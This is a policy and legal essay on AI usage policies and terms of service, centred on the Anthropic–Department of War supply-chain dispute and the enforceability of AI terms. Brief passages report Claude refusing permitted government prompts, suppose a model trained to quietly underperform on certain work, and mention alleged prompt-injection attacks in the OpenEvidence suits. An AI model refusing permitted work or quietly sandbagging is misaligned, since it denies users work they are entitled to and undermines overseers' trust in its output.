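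A promise to keep the old terms for one version of a hosted model lasts only as long as the provider chooses to keep that version running. Ante's point about bug fixes applies here too, because people can't keep using a product under its old terms once it stops working.

### How far a fee resembles a safety rule

Unity's fee moved money from developers to Unity. A safety rule may cost the provider revenue, so it does not automatically raise the same suspicion of exploitation. The provider may also have learned something about the model that it could not have known at release, whereas Unity knew from the start that it would want to make money.

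However, a use restriction can be worse for the user than a fee. A company can pay a fee, pass it on to customers or limit it by choosing another plan, but a ban may leave the records firm with no product. Bans also tend to affect only a few customers at a time. Unity and Wizards retreated within weeks because thousands of people complained publicly about the same change. A handful of medical-software firms could not expect that kind of support.

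Unity's more recent terms come closer to an acceptable-use policy. Its Editor terms of June 2026 still rule out a runtime fee for games made with Unity 6 or earlier. But on the same day, Unity changed its general terms in a way that developers read as a ban on controlling Unity with unapproved AI agents, according to Roboin's *Unity Terms update raises concerns over a ban on third-party AI* (2026). Unity's support account replied on Reddit that the company was only clarifying old language and that agents working on a developer's own machine were fine. Some developers of such tools had already taken their projects offline. The promise Unity's customers won in 2023 was mostly about fees and gave them little assurance about which tools they could use.

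The OGL is a closer match for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Publishers already had the rules text, much as a firm that has downloaded a model has its weights, and the dispute was about whether the owner could withdraw permission to use the text. A customer of a hosted model needs the provider to keep supplying it, and it is harder to argue that a past offer obliges a company to do that indefinitely.

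Neither case is much of a guide to loosening terms. Developers rarely object to being allowed to do more, but other people may have relied on the restriction. The competitor that hired clinicians to comply with a review rule is one example, and an engineer who joined Google because of its weapons pledge would be another. Both changed their position because of the old terms, which is what Fuller and Perdue meant by reliance. If reliance alone justified keeping old terms, they could ask a company to keep a restriction that its customers wanted removed.

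## The view that the customer or the state should decide what is allowed

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out two military uses. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to drop both restrictions. Anthropic defended the existing terms, whereas Unity and Wizards of the Coast had tried to impose new terms on people who wanted to keep the old ones.

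People who take the department's side think a provider should supply the model and let its customer decide, within the law, how to use it. Their case is strongest when the customer is an elected government. Voters can remove such a government, legislators can change the laws it works under, and courts can stop it when it breaks them. A supplier's usage policy has no comparable checks, since the company's employees write it and can rewrite it next month. President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, both made claims that deserve an answer, though they mixed them with insults. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and Hegseth wrote that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

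Another worry is that a company may stop an operation it knows little about. Suppose an intelligence unit uses Claude to sort intercepted messages, and a lawyer at Anthropic decides that the work has drifted into mass surveillance. The unit might then have to stop on the company's judgment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

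The argument is weaker for private customers. An insurer could also say that it should answer only to the law, but it is no more elected than the AI developer. Allowing such a customer any lawful use only moves the decision from one company to another.

### From two years of use to an ultimatum

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin set out a largely undisputed history. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, through Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without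 a person making the decision.

For a long time the department did not treat these limits as dangerous. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

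Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

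On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. The order extended to all of its AI suppliers a demand that had previously applied to one company.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later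 found these threats hard to reconcile, because using the act implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for those that needed to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3 under two statutes. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very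 close here."

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress sends challenges under one of the two statutes, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. That statute is part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Lin, a trial judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in the case under the other statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the government in the § 4713 case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The table draws on Lin's order and on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appellate opinion at length.

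| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a system, whatever the motive |
| Were Anthropic's limits contractual or technical? | Contractual: Anthropic had no means of enforcing them inside the department's systems | Technical too: Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version |
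| How far did the department depend on Anthropic? | It tested each model before using it and could choose another vendor | It could not stay on old versions, so it remained exposed to Anthropic's choices |
| Why did the government act? | To make an example of a public critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the government had to hear it first | Yes, the government could hear it afterwards |
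| Who won? | Anthropic, on nearly all its claims | The government, so the exclusion of Claude stands |

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that definition. The 2018 law does not require an adversary. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the law broadly, taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the model and denies the customer a function. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so Anthropic's good intentions made no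 difference.

Henderson thought this reading took the word "manipulate" out of context. The same list contains "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggested to her that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She concluded that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. On the majority's reading, she warned, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, emphasizes this warning. The worry is reasonable even for people who think the department should set its own limits, since a supplier's open negotiation over a clause could be treated as evidence of risk.

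The courts do disagree about why the government acted. Lin relied partly on a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, in which Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. She also noted that the two restrictions had been in force for two years and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential. The same panel had already taken that view of the department's reason in April, when it refused to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

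Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority on this point, because he told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by signing. But besides Claude's exclusion from military systems, Lin was judging the order to every federal agency, including those with no role in national security, and the ban on contractors' unrelated business. A disagreement over one clause in a defence contract explains those measures much less well.

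### Whether the limits were in the contract or in the model

The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California showed that once Anthropic had handed over a Claude Gov model, it could not alter the model, shut it down or read the department's prompts. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see them and the tool could not block anything. The government's lawyers offered no evidence to the contrary. The evidence did not support the warnings in Michael's memo about hidden "backdoors" and a supplier that could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, though the department would have had good reason to fear such a supplier. For the deployed model, Anthropic's two limits were promises by the department, and Anthropic could not directly check whether the department kept them.

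Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered for the majority that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such case, from 2025, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

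Each court was right about a different period, because a usage policy cannot stop a model that already runs on the customer's systems, but the company that trains the next model can make it refuse more. Lin answered that the department tests each new version on its own scenarios before approving it. The government replied that such models are too opaque for testing to find everything. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

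If that is so, an "any lawful use" clause is a poor remedy. A supplier can sign the clause and still train a model that refuses certain work or quietly does it badly. The government's own lawyers told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the department's contractual rights. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, which left only the department's distrust of Anthropic to distinguish the company from its rivals. A company with strong objections to a use may be more likely to train them into its product, as a defender of the majority could argue, but Anthropic had at least told the department exactly which uses it objected to.

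Michael also complained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack could hardly be expected to wait for a company's permission. Lin treated the offer as part of the negotiation over the usage policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Her description is accurate, but the offer still shows how a purely contractual limit can interfere with an operation even when the customer intends to obey it.

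A second incident caused more suspicion than it probably deserved. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 3 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael wrote that Anthropic's questions raised doubts about whether it would disable its software. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

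### What a customer can do and what a state can do

A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can decline to buy. Neither Lin nor Anthropic contested the department's right to do this. Lin's preliminary injunction in March expressly left the department free to move to another provider by lawful means, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. A supplier's policy no longer binds a customer that has left, so the department did not need a special power to escape Anthropic's veto.

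The department would still have needed time to remove Anthropic's products. Its chief information officer allowed up to 180 days, and Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the department was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the delay is also evidence that the department depended on Anthropic, and supporters of the government can fairly say that a military should avoid depending on any supplier that reserves a right to object.

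The majority thought the Secretary could deal with the problem by "making a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of a new technology. This is the clearest judicial support for the view that the state should decide. But it concerns what the government buys for its own systems, and gives much less support to the ban on contractors' private business, which the majority did not have to defend.

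Lin distinguished more sharply between the government's power as a buyer and its sovereign power. The government acts as a buyer when it ends a contract or refuses to award one, and courts give it more latitude when it does. It uses sovereign power, which no ordinary customer has, when it tells third parties not to deal with a company. A hospital that adopts the department's argument and insists on "any lawful use" can therefore end or refuse a contract if the provider doesn't agree, but it can't tell its own suppliers to stop buying from that provider.

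The government's measures also affected people who had built on Claude. One of Anthropic's partners moved to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company, worried about what would happen if they stayed. Technology trade groups told Lin about terminated contracts and products that their members would have to redesign. These firms had accepted Anthropic's usage policy and had no dispute with either side. The state's sudden order harmed some of them as much as a sudden change of terms by the provider would have.

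Neither ruling is final. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The government had separately appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western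 states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The civilian contract clause

While the courts considered the designations, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for agencies across the federal government, tried to write the department's principle into civilian contracts. In March 2026 it drafted a standard clause for AI purchases, numbered 552.239-7001, which would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's system for any lawful government purpose. The GSA removed that licence in June. The final clause took effect on October 19. It sets notice and testing periods and overrides a supplier's terms of service wherever the two conflict.

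The rule on conflicts helps an agency only if the agency has a contractual right that the supplier's terms contradict. Suppose a supplier's usage policy forbids scoring people who apply for benefits, and an agency wants to do this in a way the law allows. With the March licence in its contract, the agency could have pointed to a right to go ahead and treated the ban as a conflicting term. Without the licence, it has to find that right elsewhere in the clause or the contract. If the right is not there, there is no conflict and the supplier's ban can stand.

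The rule still gives agencies a protection that few private customers have. A provider may be able to change its usage policy by posting a new version on its website, but it cannot use that version to take back a right that the clause grants. The medical-records firm described earlier signed the provider's standard contract and has no such protection. The final clause therefore lets an agency hold a supplier to the terms it agreed to without requiring it to allow every lawful use, which is less control than Hegseth wanted.

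### When the law has not caught up

A term that permits "any lawful use" restricts only what the law already prohibits. Amodei argued that legislators wrote the existing surveillance rules when watching a whole population took an enormous number of people. An agency might lawfully hold location records, social-media posts and purchase histories for millions of Americans but have enough staff to read only a fraction of them. A model could read them all and write a profile of each person. Every step might be legal even though no legislature ever chose to allow the result.

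The customer also makes the first judgment about what is lawful. A department that signs an "any lawful use" contract will consult its own lawyers, often in secret. Courts can correct a bad judgment only if a case reaches them, and the people under surveillance may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

The government replies that elected officials should fill gaps in the law. If Americans want tighter limits on surveillance, Congress can pass them, and those limits will apply whichever company supplies the software. On this view, a private company that fills the gap with its own rule has made a political choice for everyone, and its next chief executive may choose differently. During the negotiations, Michael asked Amodei to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon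 Systems* (2026) set out potential issues for Congress.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a usage policy should settle such questions permanently, but it is less convincing as a reason to force a supplier to drop its limits in the meantime. The official who asks for trust runs the agency whose conduct is in question, and Congress had not voted to authorise the uses that Anthropic refused. A company that declines to sell for a particular purpose also does not prevent the government from pursuing it. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and within hours of cutting off Anthropic it had a deal with OpenAI.

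Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, unlike its objection to surveillance, rested mainly on Claude's reliability, which a new statute would not improve. Anthropic trained Claude and knows a good deal about how it fails, so the military has reason to listen. But the department runs its own tests, and it knows far more than Anthropic about targets, rules of engagement and the mistakes a human operator would have made. Lin relied on that testing to dismiss the fear of sabotage. If the department can test well enough to find hidden flaws in a model, it can probably also judge whether the model is fit to fire a weapon. That would make Anthropic's claim to decide the question weaker than its claim about surveillance.

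## The view that use limits belong in law and private terms carry little force

Anthropic and the Department of War both thought a usage policy was worth fighting over. People who hold the fourth view think that many usage policies for AI would do badly in court, and that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) makes the most thorough legal case for this view. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. Their argument concerns US law.

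Henderson and Lemley begin by asking whether a provider can control what people do with something it gives them but doesn't own. They think AI companies may be in much the same position as the publisher of a dictionary, which can't stop readers from using a word they learned there.

### Whether there is anything to license

A copyright owner can let people copy a work on certain conditions. Anyone who copies it without meeting those conditions may infringe the copyright, and the owner can sue them even if the two have never dealt with each other. Open-source software licences work this way. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI licences can work the same way, because copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights or its output.

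Model output lacks the human author that US copyright law requires. The Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. A user can ask for a poem about copyright in Shakespeare's style, but the model determines the rhymes and the words, so the Office will not register the poem. If anyone contributed enough to count as its author, it would be the user, not the company that trained the model. Providers seldom claim to own the output.

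The case against copyright in weights is similar. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a long string of numbers that hardly anyone can read. They argue that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

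A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, or argue that the model stores works the developer owns. But most developers scrape other people's data and filter it automatically, which involves little creativity. The storage argument would be reckless for a company defending itself against authors who say its model contains copies of their books. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can run the same weights with different software.

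### What is left for contract

Without copyright, the provider has to rely on contract. US courts readily enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them, and most enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking "I agree". Whether that user has also agreed to later changes is a separate question. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer posts thousands of Claude's answers online and another company trains a model on them, that company never accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic might sue the customer, but it would struggle to prove what the posts had cost it.

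Under the doctrine of preemption, federal copyright law may displace even the claim against the customer. The Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Congress left facts and ideas out of copyright so that everyone could use them, and a company could defeat that purpose by recreating copyright's restrictions in its online terms.

Courts disagree about how far copyright law overrides private terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts follow it. The Second Circuit ruled differently in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law displaced its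 contract claim.

A state-law claim can also fail because it obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. Judge William Alsup relied on this in his 2024 ruling on a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public web data. Alsup held that X was trying to enforce "its own private copyright system" over posts that belonged to its users. He added that the case did not involve a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties. The Department of War, which argued with Anthropic over individual clauses, would therefore get little help from his ruling. The medical-records firm might get more, because it accepted standard terms it had no chance to negotiate.

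Other laws give companies little help in enforcing their terms. Website owners once used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to sue people who broke their terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a system do not violate the act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office does not count using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards as breaking a lock. California courts reject claims of trespass against a website's servers unless the visitor harmed the servers themselves.

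### Bans on competing and rules against harm

Many AI providers forbid customers to train competing models on their output. Meta had such a rule for Llama 2 but dropped it with Llama 3.1, asking developers instead to put "Llama" at the start of a derivative model's name. Henderson and Lemley think these bans are the least likely to survive a legal challenge. They restrict the copying of material the provider doesn't own, which is close to what Genius tried to do. They also restrain competition, which may violate antitrust law. And the companies look hypocritical for imposing them, because they argue in court that training on other people's writing is fair use.

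Responsible-use rules have a better chance. Henderson and Lemley imagine that OpenAI sues a group for breach of contract because it used ChatGPT to write replies to real people in a disinformation campaign. The group copied text, but OpenAI objects to what the group did with it, so a court could decide that the claim is different in kind from a copyright claim. Specific rules that have little to do with copying would be the most likely to survive. A clause that Midjourney, an image-generation company, once used would probably fail, because it threatened to collect money from users who infringed somebody else's copyright. If other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning, they could refuse to enforce even sensible safety rules.

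A rule that a clinician must review medical summaries has about as little to do with copying as a use limit can. It is specific, it protects patients, and the records firm accepted the contract directly, so the firm would be unwise to count on a court striking the rule down. Henderson and Lemley's argument is much more damaging to clauses that protect a provider's business, such as Anthropic's ban on unauthorised training.

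Providers have the strongest commercial reason to sue over the clauses that least deserve enforcement. Anthropic may lose sales to a rival model trained on Claude's output, while an unreviewed medical summary mostly endangers other people. Henderson and Lemley expect providers to enforce their competitive terms long before their responsible-use terms.

### The record in court

Henderson and Lemley found that no model creator had yet sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its use terms. Providers had suspended accounts, and Meta had sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama but gave up as the copies spread. Nobody had sued the many people who used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, although its licence prohibits this. San Francisco's city attorney sued websites that had adapted open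 models for this purpose, but under California's law on unfair business practices rather than a model licence.

Cost is a poor explanation for AI companies' reluctance to sue over their terms, since they can afford lawyers and do sue each other over other matters. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through former employees, a claim that Judge Lin dismissed for a second time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Henderson and Lemley suspect that providers are wary of the precedent they would set by winning. If a company that trains on scraped websites established that online terms are enforceable, the owners of those websites might use that precedent against it.

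An exception to that finding soon came in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, which offers a medical chatbot, sued a Canadian rival called Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence gave unlimited access only to people who supplied a medical licence number and attested, through its terms of use, that they were professionals. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs written to make a model reveal or do something its maker intended to prevent. OpenEvidence claimed breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, and violations of the anti-hacking and anti-circumvention statutes, so the case could have tested most of the doctrines that Henderson and Lemley had just surveyed.

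Camilla Hrdy, a law professor writing for Rutgers, expected the trade-secret claim to look very strong at first. Trade-secret law normally allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. But some courts have held that a person who knowingly breaks terms of use to get information has acquired it improperly. If other courts agree, a provider could use its terms to support a trade-secret claim even where a contract claim would fail. Henderson and Lemley think preemption may block such a claim too.

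OpenEvidence filed similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health in June 2025. It dropped its case against Pathway that October because Doximity had bought Pathway, and it planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity suit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). A week later it told a court that it had settled with Veracity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). It also settled with Doximity (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

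These cases show that an AI company will plead a breach of its terms, but none ended in a judgment on whether such terms are enforceable. All three defendants were competitors. In a filing summarised by Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025), Doximity complained that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition". Henderson and Lemley feared that this kind of lawsuit would come first, and it reveals very little about how a court would treat a rule on clinical review.

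Larger providers have taken their complaints about distillation to governments. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used unauthorised distillation to improve its models, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of breaking its terms of service by generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and policymakers. These appeals fit the view that private terms are weak only loosely, because a company in China is hard to sue in the United States even when the contract is valid.

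### Statutes in place of private terms

Henderson and Lemley conclude that "statutory provisions, not private fiat" should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. Like the Department of War's supporters, they prefer rules made by people who answer to the public. A statute also binds people who never signed anything, including someone who downloads a model from a site that has removed its licence. Many of the worst uses that acceptable-use policies prohibit, such as making child sexual abuse material, are already illegal, and legislators can ban others. Henderson and Lemley don't want a law for everything, and they oppose proposals to ban open models.

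Distillation shows why it might help to have public officials draw the lines. A memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, distinguished mass distillation, particularly by China, from the small-scale kind that AI labs routinely use to train smaller models, according to Gizmodo (2026). Although the memo is not a statute, it is an attempt to separate harmful copying from ordinary research, and providers' bans on training competing models are often much blunter.

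An obvious objection to relying on law is that legislation is slow. Anthropic gave five weeks' notice of its rule on machinery that could injure people, and few legislatures could have debated such a rule in that time. Private terms can also cover some hate speech and disinformation that the First Amendment prevents US lawmakers from banning, and Henderson and Lemley accept that enforceable terms would give providers a way to limit such speech.

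Lawmakers and officials also rely on private terms. California's AI Transparency Act makes providers embed a hidden marker in generated content and require their licensees, by contract, to keep the system able to add it. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, described a possible system in which the government would approve model licences before release. Henderson and Lemley think such plans put too much trust in documents that may be unenforceable.

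The California law is better designed than this criticism suggests, because it also requires the licensee to stop using the system once the provider has revoked the licence. That duty comes from the statute and doesn't depend on copyright. Legislators could support other safety terms in the same way, provided they named them. A law that required everyone to follow any terms a provider later wrote would be much harder to defend.

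Other scholars worry that private terms have too much force. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 AI tools and found that all of them had terms. The overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. US courts treat such terms as contracts, so providers can use them to decide who pays for copyright infringement or where a user may sue before judges and legislators have settled those questions. These clauses have a stronger legal basis than a ban on training rival models because they allocate risk between a company and its own users and don't require the company to own a model's output.

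Newman and Sawicki cite earlier research showing that even void terms deter people, and they propose penalties for companies that overuse one-sided terms. Henderson and Lemley, like Klyman, think some businesses may obey doubtful terms out of caution, and they report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results.

### What survives when the terms change

If a term fails because the provider owns nothing it can license, rewriting the term won't make it enforceable. A new ban on training rival models faces the same preemption argument as the old one. But a provider can fix other defects by making users click to accept its terms or by replacing a vague prohibition with a precise one. Anthropic's more detailed weapons rule may be easier to enforce than the old one, even if it barely changed what customers could do.

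A provider of hosted models can also enforce a new rule without going to court when it detects a violation. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, and no judge had to decide whether its usage policy was a valid contract. The medical-records firm faces the same risk. Even if it could prove that no court would award damages for breaking the June 1 rule on clinical review, the provider could still close its account on June 2. To stop that, the firm would need a right to continued service, and the weakness of the provider's copyright does not give it one.

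A court might enforce the firm's promise to cover the provider's costs if a patient sues, even if it refuses to enforce some of the use restrictions. Courts are more willing to enforce a promise to pay money than a restriction on copying, including where they read preemption broadly.

A company that loosens a term courts might not enforce gives up less than it seems to. If OpenAI could never have won damages for a forbidden military use, then by deleting the ban it mainly lost a ground for closing accounts and some influence over cautious customers. The people the ban was meant to protect lost something only if OpenAI would have acted on it or customers would have obeyed it.

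A developer of open-weight models can't enforce its terms by closing a user's account. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, it would have to rely on a contract with each person who downloaded the model, and someone who got a copy from a friend may never have agreed to one.

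## Whether new terms bind the existing users of a hosted model

Customers of a hosted model have nearly always agreed to the provider's terms, by clicking or signing, before getting an account. It is less clear whether they also agreed to terms the provider wrote later. Ordinarily, one party can't change a contract without the other's consent. A company can ask for that consent in advance with a unilateral modification clause, but both US and EU law limit what it can do with one.

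### The clauses

Two people who use the same model can have different rights depending on where they live. The US version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) sets no notice period. Anthropic can revise the terms at its discretion, and anyone who keeps using Claude after it posts new terms has agreed to them. In the European version, Anthropic promises at least 30 days' notice of changes likely to affect the user, and a refund for the unused part of a subscription if the user leaves. British consumers have the same rights. Consumer law is the most likely explanation for the difference, since the product is the same.

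Outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are more generous to consumers than Anthropic's American terms. Google (2024) promised "reasonable advance notice" of service changes that hurt users, but with broad exceptions.

| Contract | Notice of a harmful change | Exceptions | What a user who objects can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | 30 days, by email or in the product | None stated | Stop using the service, usually without a refund |
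| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 30 days if OpenAI judges the change material | Changes the law requires | Stop using the service |
| Anthropic, US consumers | No fixed period | Not needed | Stop using the service |
| Anthropic, European consumers | At least 30 days | Changes in the law, security | Leave beforehand with a partial refund |
| Anthropic, businesses | 30 days from posting or notice | Changes in the law | End the contract at any time |
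| Google, consumers outside the EU (2024) | "Reasonable" | Abuse, legal duties, security | Export their content |

Google's terms for business customers were similar to Anthropic's. Under the 2020 Google Cloud contract, material changes took effect 30 days after posting, or immediately if they concerned new functions.

Under OpenAI's May 2025 contract for business customers, later updates to the agreement or the usage policies did not apply to an order if OpenAI and the customer had both signed the order form. The exceptions were updates required by law and features that OpenAI launched after the signing. This protected customers large enough to get a signed form until they renewed, but not those who ordered through an automated web page. OpenAI has since issued a newer version of the contract, effective January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies'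 terms.

Customers without a signed form also had a limited right to leave. Under the 2025 contract, anyone who disagreed with an update could terminate under Section 11, but that section applied only if the other side had materially breached the contract, closed down or become insolvent. A separate clause let customers leave if an update materially reduced what the service could do, provided they acted within five business days. A firm that had committed to spend $100,000 over a year could therefore have stopped using the model because of a new rule and still owed the money.

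### How common the clauses are and how often providers use them

Newman and Sawicki provide the best figures on how common it is for terms to allow one-sided changes. Between January and May 2025, they collected the terms of 86 AI products, drawn from a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI sites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. In 83 of the products (96.5%), one party could change the terms without the other's consent, and in 47 it could do so without meaningful notice. Some providers promised only to update the "last revised" date at the top of the page. That is nearly worthless as notice, since earlier research found that about 0.2% of internet users in a large sample ever clicked through to the terms.

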